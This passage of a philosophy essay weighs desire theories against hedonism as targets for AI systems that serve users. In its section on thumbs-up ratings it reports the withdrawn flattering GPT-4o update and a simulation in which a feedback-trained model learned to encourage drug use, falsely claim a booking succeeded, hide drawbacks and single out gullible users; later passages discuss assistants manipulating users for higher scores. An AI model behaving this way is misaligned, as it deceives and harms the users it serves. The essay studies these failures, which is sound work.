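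Few of the students thought their choices were mistakes, though a hedonist could say that those who chose the practical career were wrong about their own good. When asked about any mismatches in their answers, 7 per cent said these were mistakes and 23 per cent thought they would regret them. In a pilot question, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to choose between a world with the political and economic freedoms that women have gained and a world without them. More people chose the freedoms while expecting to be happier without them than rejected the freedoms while expecting to be happier with them. It would be odd to tell someone who chose the freedoms on those terms that she was mistaken about her own good.

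A choice can be sensible without being good for the person who makes it. Someone who puts her family's happiness before her own may knowingly give up some of her own wellbeing. In that case, her choice is evidence that she is generous rather than evidence of what benefits her.

The study is limited because the choices were hypothetical and the happiness was what people predicted, not what they went on to feel. Asking the same person both questions may also have exaggerated the difference between choices and predicted happiness. The average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions, and 7.4 when different people answered each one.

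The wording of the question also mattered. In Denver, people's choices conflicted 11 per cent of the time with their answers about which option would leave them more satisfied with life, and 17 per cent of the time with their answers about happiness. We would expect this if Plant is right that people judge their lives by comparing them with how they want them to go. The difference also means that choices will look more reliable to a researcher who measures life satisfaction than to one who measures feelings.

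### Wanting without liking

People might choose what they expect to enjoy and still not enjoy it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge has argued that the brain has partly separate systems for wanting a reward and for liking it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them. But when sugar touches their tongues, they still make the facial movements that rats make when they like a taste. Berridge and his colleagues have also found that some animals work harder for a sweet reward without showing more signs of liking it. He thinks addiction can work like this in people, who come to want a drug more without enjoying it more.

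Berridge uses "wanting" to mean a pull towards a reward. Cues such as the sight of a syringe can trigger it, and it can occur without any judgement that the reward is worth having. His work shows that a creature can pursue something it doesn't enjoy, but not how often this happens when people use their phones.

The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Many users had asked for substantial sums to give up Facebook for a month, which by the usual economic reasoning means that they benefited a lot from it. Yet those who left reported higher wellbeing than those who stayed, by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a small effect compared with how widely people's answers differed. Afterward, the people who had left used Facebook less than the others and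 put a lower price on it.

In a later trial, Allcott and colleagues gave people an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Nobody had to set a limit, but many did, and their use fell substantially. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

The limits make it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. Someone who opens an app at midnight and sets a limit at noon to block it has made two conflicting choices. An operator that records only the first will conclude that she wants more of what she has just tried to prevent. The small rise in wellbeing after leaving Facebook fits the hedonist's case, but the fall in people's valuations also helps the desire theorist, because it suggests that some of them had valued Facebook out of habit.

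### What feeds promote

Social media feeds respond mainly to behaviour, so they are a good place to look for a gap between what people do and what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited Twitter's feed in February 2023 with 806 American users (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

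Comparing the ranked tweets with recent ones from accounts users follow helps to separate the algorithm's influence from that of users' choices about whom to follow. If someone sees angry tweets in her ranked feed because she follows angry people, the recent tweets from those people will be angry too.

Users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it selected lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those tweets expressed much more anger, by 0.75. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent suggests that users preferred the ranked feed, but their stated preferences supported this only weakly for tweets in general and not at all for political tweets.

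The ranked feed's effect on how people felt overall is less clear. After reading its tweets, people felt angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), sadder (0.09) and more anxious (0.12), but also happier (0.12). Adding these up requires deciding how much happiness makes up for a given amount of anger, and some people enjoy being angry about politics. For a hedonist, the audit is evidence that the feed made people's experience more emotional, which may or may not have made it worse.

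Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that she most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the user's political opponents and tweets hostile to her own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. The users' stated preferences may therefore have reflected what they found comfortable, and were not simply wiser than their clicks.

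The audit covered a single point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer audit with 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, sampled with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. It compared the values users said they held with those expressed in posts, using a standard list of 19 values that includes tradition, caring and conformity to rules. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the posts.

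The comparison uses a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between users' own values and those the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found a similar figure for Democrats but a slightly positive one for Republicans, so the evidence that the feed goes against users' values is much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans.

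Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in how people respond to posts:

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it. According to code the company published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes may therefore see more of them, argue with those, and see even more.

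This explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8 per cent) were replies. They did not test whether replying changes the feed. A mismatch with someone's values also doesn't show that she would rather not see a post, because a person who values caring above everything may still want to read about football. The table does show that "revealed preference" is too broad a term for what feeds collect, since following an account and liking or reposting its posts reveal something different from replying to them.

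### What thumbs-up buttons reward

Thumbs-up ratings seem to have faults of their own, though they look better than clicks because users give them after reading the reply and mean them as approval. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days after users complained that the model flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Small trials before the release had suggested that users liked the new version.

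The update included several changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Still, one would expect such ratings to encourage flattery, because each user judged her own conversation, and a compliment may seem well deserved to the person who receives it. The pattern is much easier to see across thousands of conversations.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, isolated the effect of ratings in a simulation. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that its developers had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly retrained it on conversations that simulated users had marked as especially good or bad. Other language models played the users. The conversations covered four situations, and the model learned a different way of winning approval in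 each:

- In therapy-style conversations, users said they strongly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
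- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In a further experiment on the therapy conversations, the only users who rewarded harmful encouragement were those whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up 2 per cent of all users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average ratings would not reveal this, and standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not either. Adding safety training did little to help. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

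The simulation shows that training on ratings can teach a model to target a small minority of users if those users reward harmful replies and their background information identifies them. It cannot show that real people give such ratings, because the researchers wrote that behaviour into the simulated users. They also describe the setup of the advice conversations as unrealistic.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives some evidence of how many people might be at risk. It analysed conversations on Claude.ai, the website for Anthropic's chatbot. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, and 0.076 per cent had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with that potential, though actual distortion was less common. These figures also count conversations, whereas the 2 per cent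 in the simulation counted users, and a vulnerable person doesn't necessarily reward bad advice. But the paper does suggest that real chatbot users include a minority like the one in the simulation, even if it is smaller.

### Being disposed to get something and being attracted to it

A desire theorist can deny that all this behaviour reveals the desires that matter for wellbeing. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire". In the behavioural sense, a person wants something if she is disposed to act so as to get it, so whatever she voluntarily chooses is by definition what she most wants. In the other sense, she wants something if it attracts her, meaning that she feels some enthusiasm for it and tends to view the prospect of it with pleasure.

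He takes an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, in which a man is longing for a country walk when he gets a note from a depressed acquaintance asking for company. The man goes to the acquaintance with a sinking heart. He went freely, so in the behavioural sense he wanted to visit more than he wanted to walk. But the visit held no appeal for him, and he could truthfully say that he had wanted to go for a walk.

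Heathwood holds that only attraction matters to wellbeing. He supports this with cases that other desire theories handle badly. In one, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza, and you insist that your friend take it. You never regret this, so on a behavioural reading of desire, you got what you most wanted and are better off. That seems wrong, since you gave something up. On Heathwood's view, you lost the slice that appealed to you and gained only the satisfaction of a principle.

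The distinction does not exclude desires just because they are unselfish. If you would have loved to see your friend enjoy the slice and felt ashamed of taking it, giving it away may have been best for you too.

It also offers a new answer to Parfit's case of the addict. If the drug holds no appeal for him and he just finds himself taking it, each dose does him no good. He is like the man in the philosopher Warren Quinn's example, whose odd mental state makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in hearing anything. If the drug does appeal to him, Heathwood accepts that the addict benefits, but points out that Parfit's drug is harmless and plentiful, so supplying it is more like introducing someone to a new food than making him an addict.

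Attraction is harder to measure than choice, since people can choose things that don't attract them, but Heathwood does not count this against his theory. He notes that Railton's resonance constraint is about what a person would find "compelling or attractive". A theory that counted bare dispositions would lose much of the appeal of desire theories.

### How much the distinction explains

Of these findings, it best explains the replies on X. A woman who answers an insulting post is disposed to answer it, and a feed can correctly predict that she will, but it doesn't follow that reading insults appeals to her. The feed wrongly treats her disposition to reply as attraction, so a desire theorist can say that showing her more insults satisfies no desire that matters.

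Someone who opens Facebook on their phone forty times a day out of habit, without looking forward to it, may be a little like the man with the radios. This could explain why some people were no worse off, and perhaps better off, without Facebook. But the trials did not measure whether each visit had appealed to the person beforehand, and many no doubt did.

A student may pick the practical career out of prudence, with no enthusiasm for it, and then the desire theorist can agree with the hedonist that her choice is a poor guide to her good. Or the career's status and sense of purpose may excite her. In that case she is choosing what attracts her, even though she expects to be less happy overall, and the two theories disagree about whether she is better off. Benjamin and colleagues asked which option would bring more purpose and status but not how strongly these appealed to the students, so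 their data don't show which case is more common.

The distinction doesn't matter in the case of the false booking, because the user is attracted to the trip and wants the ticket in both senses. Her thumbs-up is misleading because she falsely believes she has a ticket. On any desire theory that requires a desire to be satisfied in fact, she has gained nothing from the lie. A hedonist reaches much the same verdict, since her few hours of pleasure will end at the airport.

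The therapy conversations are a harder case for the desire theorist, because in them the user is attracted to what is bad for him. A man who longs for a drug finds it intensely appealing, and when he approves of a chatbot that urges him to take it, his rating may accurately reflect that attraction. Heathwood describes a similar case, in which a smoker craves cigarettes but resists them for a month for the sake of his health, which doesn't appeal to him. According to Heathwood, the month was bad for the smoker because smoking was what appealed to him, and it was worth enduring only for what came later.

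So the desire theorist has to accept that the rating accurately measured the man's desire at that moment, and object that it left out all the later desires the drug will frustrate, such as those for health, work and company. This objection is reasonable, and it matches the hedonist's complaint that the rating leaves out later misery. But it concerns timing, so even a perfect instrument for detecting attraction would not remove it. If anything, a chatbot that could detect attraction would become better at finding people's cravings.

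Stated preferences have a related weakness. When Twitter users said which tweets they wanted to see, some may have reported what appealed to them and others what they thought a sensible person ought to read. The second kind of answer expresses an ideal, and acting on it could be like the smoker's abstinence or the gift of the pizza. Moving from clicks to surveys will therefore only sometimes bring an AI system closer to the desires that Heathwood thinks matter, because a click is sometimes the better sign of attraction.

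The desire theorist's reply also risks becoming too easy. Whenever someone gets what she chose and is no happier, the theorist can say that it never truly attracted her. This claim is empty unless we can tell whether something attracts her without checking whether it pleased her. Heathwood's account of pleasure makes this hard, because it implies that anyone who is still attracted to a thing and knows that she has it must be pleased. She could then fail to enjoy what she had wanted only if the attraction had faded or she was wrong about what she had. The reply would succeed, but largely by making desire theory and hedonism agree about every good that people are aware of. Heathwood says that his argument about the two senses of desire does not depend on this account of pleasure, and a desire theorist who wants a real alternative to hedonism may prefer to do without it.

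### A study that would separate the two readings

None of the experiments measured choice, attraction and pleasure in the same people. A study that did could show users of a feed short descriptions of items and ask how much each one appealed to them and, separately, whether they thought they ought to read it. The researchers would record which items the users clicked but decide at random which ones they received, so that getting an item did not depend on having chosen it. While the users were reading, the researchers would briefly ask them whether the item still appealed to them and how they felt. The researchers would follow up over the next few months to ask about later regrets and frustrated plans.

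The possible results would bear on the dispute in different ways:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Appeal predicts enjoyment well, and clicks predict it badly | The desire theorist's reply: clicks are a poor measure of the desires that matter |
| Items appeal beforehand but lose their appeal during reading | Neither side, if only desires that last until the event count |
| Items go on appealing while people read them, but people do not enjoy them | The hedonist's claim that satisfied desires and happiness diverge, and a felt-quality view of pleasure against Heathwood's |

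The second result would resemble Heathwood's example of a childhood cereal that he wanted until he tasted it. The third would be the most interesting, because mismeasured desire could no longer explain the gap, but also the hardest to establish. People may not be good at telling whether something appeals to them, and a person who says that an item still appeals to her may only be keeping her answers consistent.

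Even the third result would leave the philosophical question open. It would show that people can have what attracts them without being happy, which a desire theorist could welcome if she accepts that some goods bring no pleasure. She and the hedonist would still disagree about whether the person had benefited, even though they agreed on every measurement.

The simple desire theory and hedonism disagree most clearly when people never find out whether they got what they wanted. Suppose researchers ask participants to name a cause that attracts them, then donate to the causes of a randomly chosen half without telling anyone. The two groups will report the same moods and click on the same things. The simple desire theory implies that participants whose causes received the money are better off if it brings about what they wanted, while hedonism implies that they are not. No further data about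 the participants could show which theory is right.

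## What an AI system could aim at instead of present preferences

Developers have to choose an objective before philosophers agree about the secret donations. Clicks and ratings record what people want now, and people may want things out of ignorance or habit, or because a system has encouraged them to. Philosophers, AI researchers and AI companies have suggested other targets: what a person would want if she knew more, the desires she wants to have, what she values, what a good assistant would do for her, and her wellbeing itself. For each target, we can ask whether it still depends on desires that the person might not have had, which would make its value extrinsic in Korsgaard's sense, and who decides when she disagrees with the system about her own good.

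### The case for keeping to preferences

One can defend serving people's preferences without accepting a desire theory of wellbeing. Even if hedonists are right that Plant's miserable painter would be better off as an accountant, an AI system should not necessarily steer her into accountancy, because how she lives is her decision. Someone who respects her autonomy can help her keep painting while believing it is bad for her. OpenAI similarly aimed to maximise users' autonomy, as far as was safe and feasible, in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the public guidelines for how its models should behave.

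Respect for autonomy supports serving people's decisions much more than it supports serving their clicks. The painter has decided how to live, but a man who lingers over an insulting post has not decided anything. Respect for autonomy also does not permit a system to change what people want. The adviser who replaced a woman's novel with videos gave her what she came to want, but only by making a decision that was hers to make.

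Preferences are also easier to observe than happiness, though they are less directly observable than economists have sometimes supposed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, cites Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot rule out even the hypothesis that people are trying to frustrate their own preferences. A man who orders coffee every morning may love coffee, or he may hate it and be deliberately choosing what he dislikes. We reject the second explanation because of what we assume about people, not because of anything in his orders. Preferences do have a practical advantage, since a person can correct a system that gets hers wrong.

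Finally, a developer that serves preferences need not choose a theory of happiness for everybody. Hedonists, life satisfaction theorists and defenders of the emotional view would give it conflicting instructions, and following any of them could leave users with a good they don't care about. Woodard calls this worry the alienation objection in *Hybrid Theories*. He mentions Guy Fletcher's observation that a person may be happy without valuing happiness. This is a good argument for letting people decide, but it doesn't show that wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences, a claim as contested as the others.

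### What a person would want if she knew more

The woman who wants to reach her father's house by noon may ask for a ticket on the 10.15 because she thinks it arrives in time. If it doesn't, a good assistant tells her to take an earlier train. This doesn't override her preferences, since she would choose the earlier train if she saw the timetable.

Richard Brandt in 1979 and Peter Railton in 1986 developed theories that base a person's wellbeing on the attitudes of an idealised counterpart, who is better informed and more rational than she is, as Raibley (2010) describes them in *Well-Being and the Priority of Values*. In Railton's version, what matters is what the counterpart would want her actual self to want. This helps with Griffin's example of caviar, because the counterpart of a man who has never acquired the taste need not want him to want caviar. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that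 an AI system might also infer what people would come to want if they thought harder about it.

Informed desires are still contingent, since two people who knew everything relevant could want different things. Information also doesn't remove every odd desire. Woodard discusses Richard Kraut's example of a man who spends his winters with a hired crew and a fleet of trucks, knocking down as many icicles as he can before they melt. He is not mistaken about icicles, so learning more would not change his mind. Kraut thinks that if the man gets no pleasure from the project, its success does him no good.

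Connie Rosati and others argue that a person's counterpart may be too different from her to speak for her, which is a reason against letting the counterpart decide when the person and the system disagree. For example, a shy, devout woman might be choosing between a convent and a career as a nightclub singer. To be fully informed, her counterpart would need to know what both lives, and every other life open to her, are like from the inside, and someone who knew all that might no longer be shy or devout. Rosati also thinks that something can be good for a person only if she is capable of caring about it, and the actual woman may be unable to care about what the counterpart likes. Railton's version reduces this problem because his counterpart takes the actual woman's situation into account, but it doesn't fully explain why the advice of someone so unlike her should settle what is good for her.

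The objection matters more when an AI system makes the prediction. If the woman rejects its advice, the system can conclude that she would agree if she knew more, and nothing she says will prove it wrong. A better use of informed desires is to give her the information and see what she then chooses. This works well for trains but less well for the convent, because nobody could tell her everything, and a system that selects what to tell her can lead her to the choice it predicted.

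Another objection, which Woodard attributes to Kagan and Heathwood, is that informed-desire theories are objective theories in disguise. If wanting things is what makes them good for us, it seems our actual desires should be enough. According to this objection, correcting them makes sense only if some things are more worth wanting than others and better-informed people are more likely to want those things.

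In 2009 David Sobel gave a good reply on behalf of desire theorists, which is that information lets a desire respond to its object as it really is. Suppose a man wants to rent a flat because he believes the street is quiet, but buses run past it all night. He wants the flat he imagines, and he stops wanting the real one when he learns about the buses. We can say this without supposing that quiet streets are objectively better.

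The answer is less convincing for other kinds of idealisation, such as making the counterpart more imaginative or more reasonable. A theorist who keeps adding improvements until the icicle man loses interest in icicles is probably relying on an existing belief that icicles are not worth the trouble.

### Which desires she wants to have

A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that he didn't. Philosophers call this wish a second-order desire because it is about another desire. An AI system could serve people's second-order desires when these conflict with what they want at the moment, and influence people only in ways they would accept.

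Considering what people wish they wanted could separate two cases that the model by Carroll and colleagues treats alike. Diana is too tired to exercise but may still wish she felt like it. Bob, before anyone has shown him conspiracy theories, has no wish to find them appealing. On this approach, the AI trainer may nudge Diana, but the system that could show Bob conspiracy theories should leave him alone. Neither judgement requires a theory of which activities are good for people.

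Aiming at second-order desires makes the target no less contingent, because people can lose these desires like any others. It is also unclear why second-order desires should be decisive. Raibley reports the standard objection that there are desires of still higher orders. The smoker might wish he were easy-going enough not to mind his craving. If this third-order wish takes priority, the system should help him relax about smoking; if it doesn't, we need a reason to stop at the second order.

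Some second-order desires also seem bad for the people who have them. Someone with anorexia may wholeheartedly wish that she felt less hunger, and an AI system that deferred to that wish would help her starve. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses cases like this to argue that the desires people approve of having do not always represent their interests.

When a person's desires at different levels conflict, both desires are her own. Suppose a user thinks at noon about how to spend her evenings and sets a limit on her screen time. A system could enforce that limit at midnight, and this is often sensible. But someone has to decide that noon is a better time than midnight to ask what she wants, and she may disagree when midnight comes.

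### What she values

Raibley thinks desires are the wrong thing to count. A diner waiting for ketchup may want it more intensely, at that moment, than she wants anything connected with her career. If intensity determines value, getting the ketchup will do her a great deal of good. Compulsive shoppers and drivers with road rage also have strong desires for things they don't care about deeply. Raibley adopts Sumner's requirement that people's wellbeing depend on their own concerns, and argues that desire theories fail to meet it.

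He proposes a theory based on values, on which valuing something means having a favourable attitude towards it, such as desire, enjoyment or love, and identifying stably with that attitude. People can value a brother, ice hockey or an antique boat. They need not think that what they value is objectively worthwhile. For example, someone may value finishing a marathon without any opinion about whether marathons are objectively important. Judging something worthwhile is also not enough for valuing it if the person has no favourable attitude towards it.

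Raibley holds that a person does well to the extent that she realises her values and has the physical and psychological traits that dispose her to realise them. Her success should not be just luck.

This theory handles the woman with the novel better than adding up the desires she has at the time. After the adviser has worked on her, she wants the videos far more than the novel, but she may still think of herself as a writer and feel that the hours of watching are not really her own. If so, finishing the novel would do more for her than the videos. When she comes to love looking after her father, she probably identifies with the change, so it counts as good for her under the same theory.

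Her values could still have been different, so this target is contingent too, though values usually change more slowly than cravings. A patient adviser could make her identify with watching videos and maintain that identification until it was stable. Under Raibley's theory, the videos would then be a real benefit to her.

Raibley adds a condition that helps with the case of anorexia. The desires that guide a person's good must fit with her lower-level appetites and wants, and with her view of herself. If a woman with anorexia wishes not to feel hunger, her wish conflicts with her hunger. But many people's desires don't fit together. Raibley says that someone whose desires are all in a jumble should, for her own good, acquire some wholehearted ones. An AI system that followed this advice would have to help form the values it was meant to serve.

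Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give another argument for considering why people have the preferences they do. A preference only ranks one option above another, so a system that doesn't know the reasons for it will often guess wrongly about new options. If a woman always books the cheapest train, she may be short of money, or she may disapprove of spending on herself while her father is ill. She is more likely to want a first-class ticket for him if the second explanation is true.

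They suggest modelling decisions in stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then weighs the results against one another and decides. Sometimes she can't weigh them, and a single score for each option would hide this. For example, someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where she faces a serious risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom might find that neither option is better and that they are not equal either.

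A system that models a user's values as well as her present preferences has more ways to misread her. A user who asks for a doughnut recipe may not want to be told that she values her health. If the system tells her that a request conflicts with her values, she should have the chance to reply that it has misunderstood them, or that she wants the doughnuts tonight anyway.

### What a good assistant would do

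*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* rejects the idea that a person's preferences, however refined, should be what a general-purpose AI assistant aims to satisfy. The paper attacks four assumptions that it groups together as "preferentist":

| Assumption | Proposed alternative |
|---|---|
| People act, at least roughly, to maximise the satisfaction of their preferences | Model people as having limited time and attention, and several values that they cannot always compare |
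| A rational agent maximises expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good the possible outcomes are | Allow systems that do not rank every outcome against every other, and study how to reason about which preferences are acceptable |
| A system that serves one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences | Hold the system to the standards appropriate to its role |
| A system that serves many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences | Hold different systems to different standards, which the people affected have agreed on |

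Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept maximising preferences in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh price against quality and a system can reasonably maximise a score that reflects this. They also think that RLHF already relies on standards more than its name suggests. Raters who judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful are applying criteria for good replies rather than reporting which reply they would enjoy.

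They propose that a general assistant follow the ideal of a good human assistant. Such an assistant is unsure what the person wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences at work also apply at home. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and respects other people's interests as well as hers.

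They also describe a danger in training an assistant to maximise its total score over many different tasks. If it can score at most 4 by helping the woman edit her novel and at most 9 by choosing videos for her, it has a reason to persuade her to ask for videos. Building on work by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, they propose a system that ranks different ways of editing a chapter, and different ways of choosing videos, but does not rank an evening of editing against an evening of videos. It would do each task well and have no reason to steer her from one to the other. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems. Even if somebody did, a system choosing videos might still score higher by making her easier to please.

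The standards for a role do not depend on what any one user wants. A doctor, for example, shouldn't flatter patients who would like flattery. How the assistant helps a particular user will still depend on her wishes. The standards also depend on people's desires more broadly, because they rest on agreements that people might not have reached.

Roles also help explain why influence is acceptable from some people and not from others. Teachers may try to change what their pupils enjoy, but travel agents should not do this to their customers. Still, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* says that a good assistant lets people's values grow in "normatively acceptable" ways and does not manipulate them. Applying that standard requires the same distinction between good and bad changes that caused trouble for desire theories. Society would have to draw the distinction for each role, which may be easier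 than finding one rule for all roles.

When a user objects to the standard itself, other people's agreement overrides her objection, so it matters how they reach that agreement. Simply combining their preferences can go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but that doesn't show whether they think the model should produce them, all things considered.

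The result also depends on how people's preferences are combined. Training one reward model on many people's comparisons is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose 60 raters rank three replies A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. A gets 120 points, B gets 60 + 80 = 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 per cent of raters preferred A to both others.

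OpenAI has asked people directly about the standards. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes its survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed parts of it where they did not. OpenAI also wrote that no single person or institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone. A survey gives the public some influence, but less than the agreement Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind, because the company decides which answers to act on.

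### Making people happy

If present preferences are an unreliable guide, a developer might try to make users happy instead. Hedonists hold that happiness is good for people whether or not they want it, so this target passes the test that the others failed. On their view, a system could not make misery good for someone by persuading her to want it.

A system that aimed at happiness could still change people to get a better score. Suppose it measures happiness by asking users to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and a man who dislikes his job answers 5. The system might raise his answer to 8 by finding him better work. Or it might convince him that only spoiled people expect to enjoy their jobs, which could be much easier. People who live with hardship can stop minding it without anyone's help, and here the system would cause the same change deliberately. The man might also learn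 to answer 8 without feeling any different.

Measuring people's actual feelings would deal with the false reports, if anyone could do it accurately, but an AI system could still manipulate the feelings themselves. Raibley imagines a woman who finds the thought of drug-induced ecstasy repugnant and doesn't want to be someone who experiences it. Somebody tricks or forces her into spending the rest of her life in that state. Standard hedonism implies that her life is going extremely well.

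Raibley considers two hedonists who might avoid this result. Roger Crisp holds that the value of an experience depends on how enjoyable it is, which can differ from how intense it is and can be affected by qualities such as its nobility. The woman's disgust might therefore make the ecstasy less enjoyable. Raibley replies that very intense pleasure stops people from reflecting, so she may no longer feel any disgust.

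Fred Feldman holds that the pleasure that matters is an attitude towards a fact, and the woman may take no pleasure in the fact that she is having these sensations. Raibley objects that, on this view, a sunbather who simply enjoys the warmth and the sound of the surf, without thinking of any fact about them, also gets no benefit.

A hedonist can reasonably say that the woman is well off but that it was wrong to force her. A system that acted on this view could not aim only at happiness, because it would also need a rule against overriding her refusal, based on respect for her autonomy. The problem of altering people is therefore not peculiar to desire theories. A system that maximises satisfied desires can score better on its objective by changing what counts as good for someone. A system that maximises happiness cannot change what counts as good for her, but it can score better by altering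 her until she feels happy or reports that she does.

### Wellbeing in the companies' guidelines

AI companies now write about users' wellbeing as well as their requests, without making either the whole objective. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and the company uses the text in training them. Anthropic asks Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the goals behind a request, and unstated preferences, such as keeping to the same programming language. It also asks Claude to attend to the user's right to make decisions about her own life, and to her wellbeing, which Anthropic connects with long-term flourishing.

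These can conflict. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Anthropic wants Claude to voice its concerns and then try to fix it her way. If she mentions she will lose her job unless the code works, Claude might consider whether to address her stress as well as the code. Anthropic warns against paternalism. It wants Claude to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life rather than impose its own idea of what is good for her. It says people often regard flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as harmful, and see honesty and support for a person's growth as signs of real care.

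This is close to an objective list, since isolation may be bad even for a user who wants it. But Anthropic judges whether someone's reliance on Claude is acceptable partly by whether that person would endorse it on reflection, which is an informed-desire test. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and then it is fine for Claude just to provide it. The two standards could conflict in the case of a man who, after careful thought, prefers a chatbot's company to other people's. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants Claude to provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic admits that how much latitude to give users in general is a difficult question.

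Some philosophers deliberately combine the two standards. The hybrid theories that Woodard surveys say that something benefits a person only if it has objective value and the person is interested in it. A system following such a theory would not push knowledge on people who have no interest in it, or count the satisfaction of every craving as a benefit. Brad Hooker objects that a pleasant drink before bed makes someone's life a little better even if it has no objective value. The system would also still need somebody to decide what is objectively good.

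OpenAI gives the user's intentions a more central place. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October 2026 the company reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats the first as the foundation and says it means understanding what people intend and value, not following their words literally. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that when the model expects someone might not endorse a request on reflection, it should check with her. He also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with Anthropic's emphasis on character.

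Checking leaves the final decision with the user, which answers much of Rosati's worry about a better-informed self who speaks for her. But OpenAI and Anthropic both set limits that users cannot change. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the rules, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits that remain. Anthropic places safety and ethics above helpfulness when they conflict. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these texts describe. Training can produce something the developer did not intend, as it did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had to withdraw.

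In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help comparing job offers. According to Infobae, the model may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. If she has since stopped caring about predictable hours, she can say so, and the comparison will change. The system can do this without determining whether her new preference is better than her old one, although it may have helped to form the new one.
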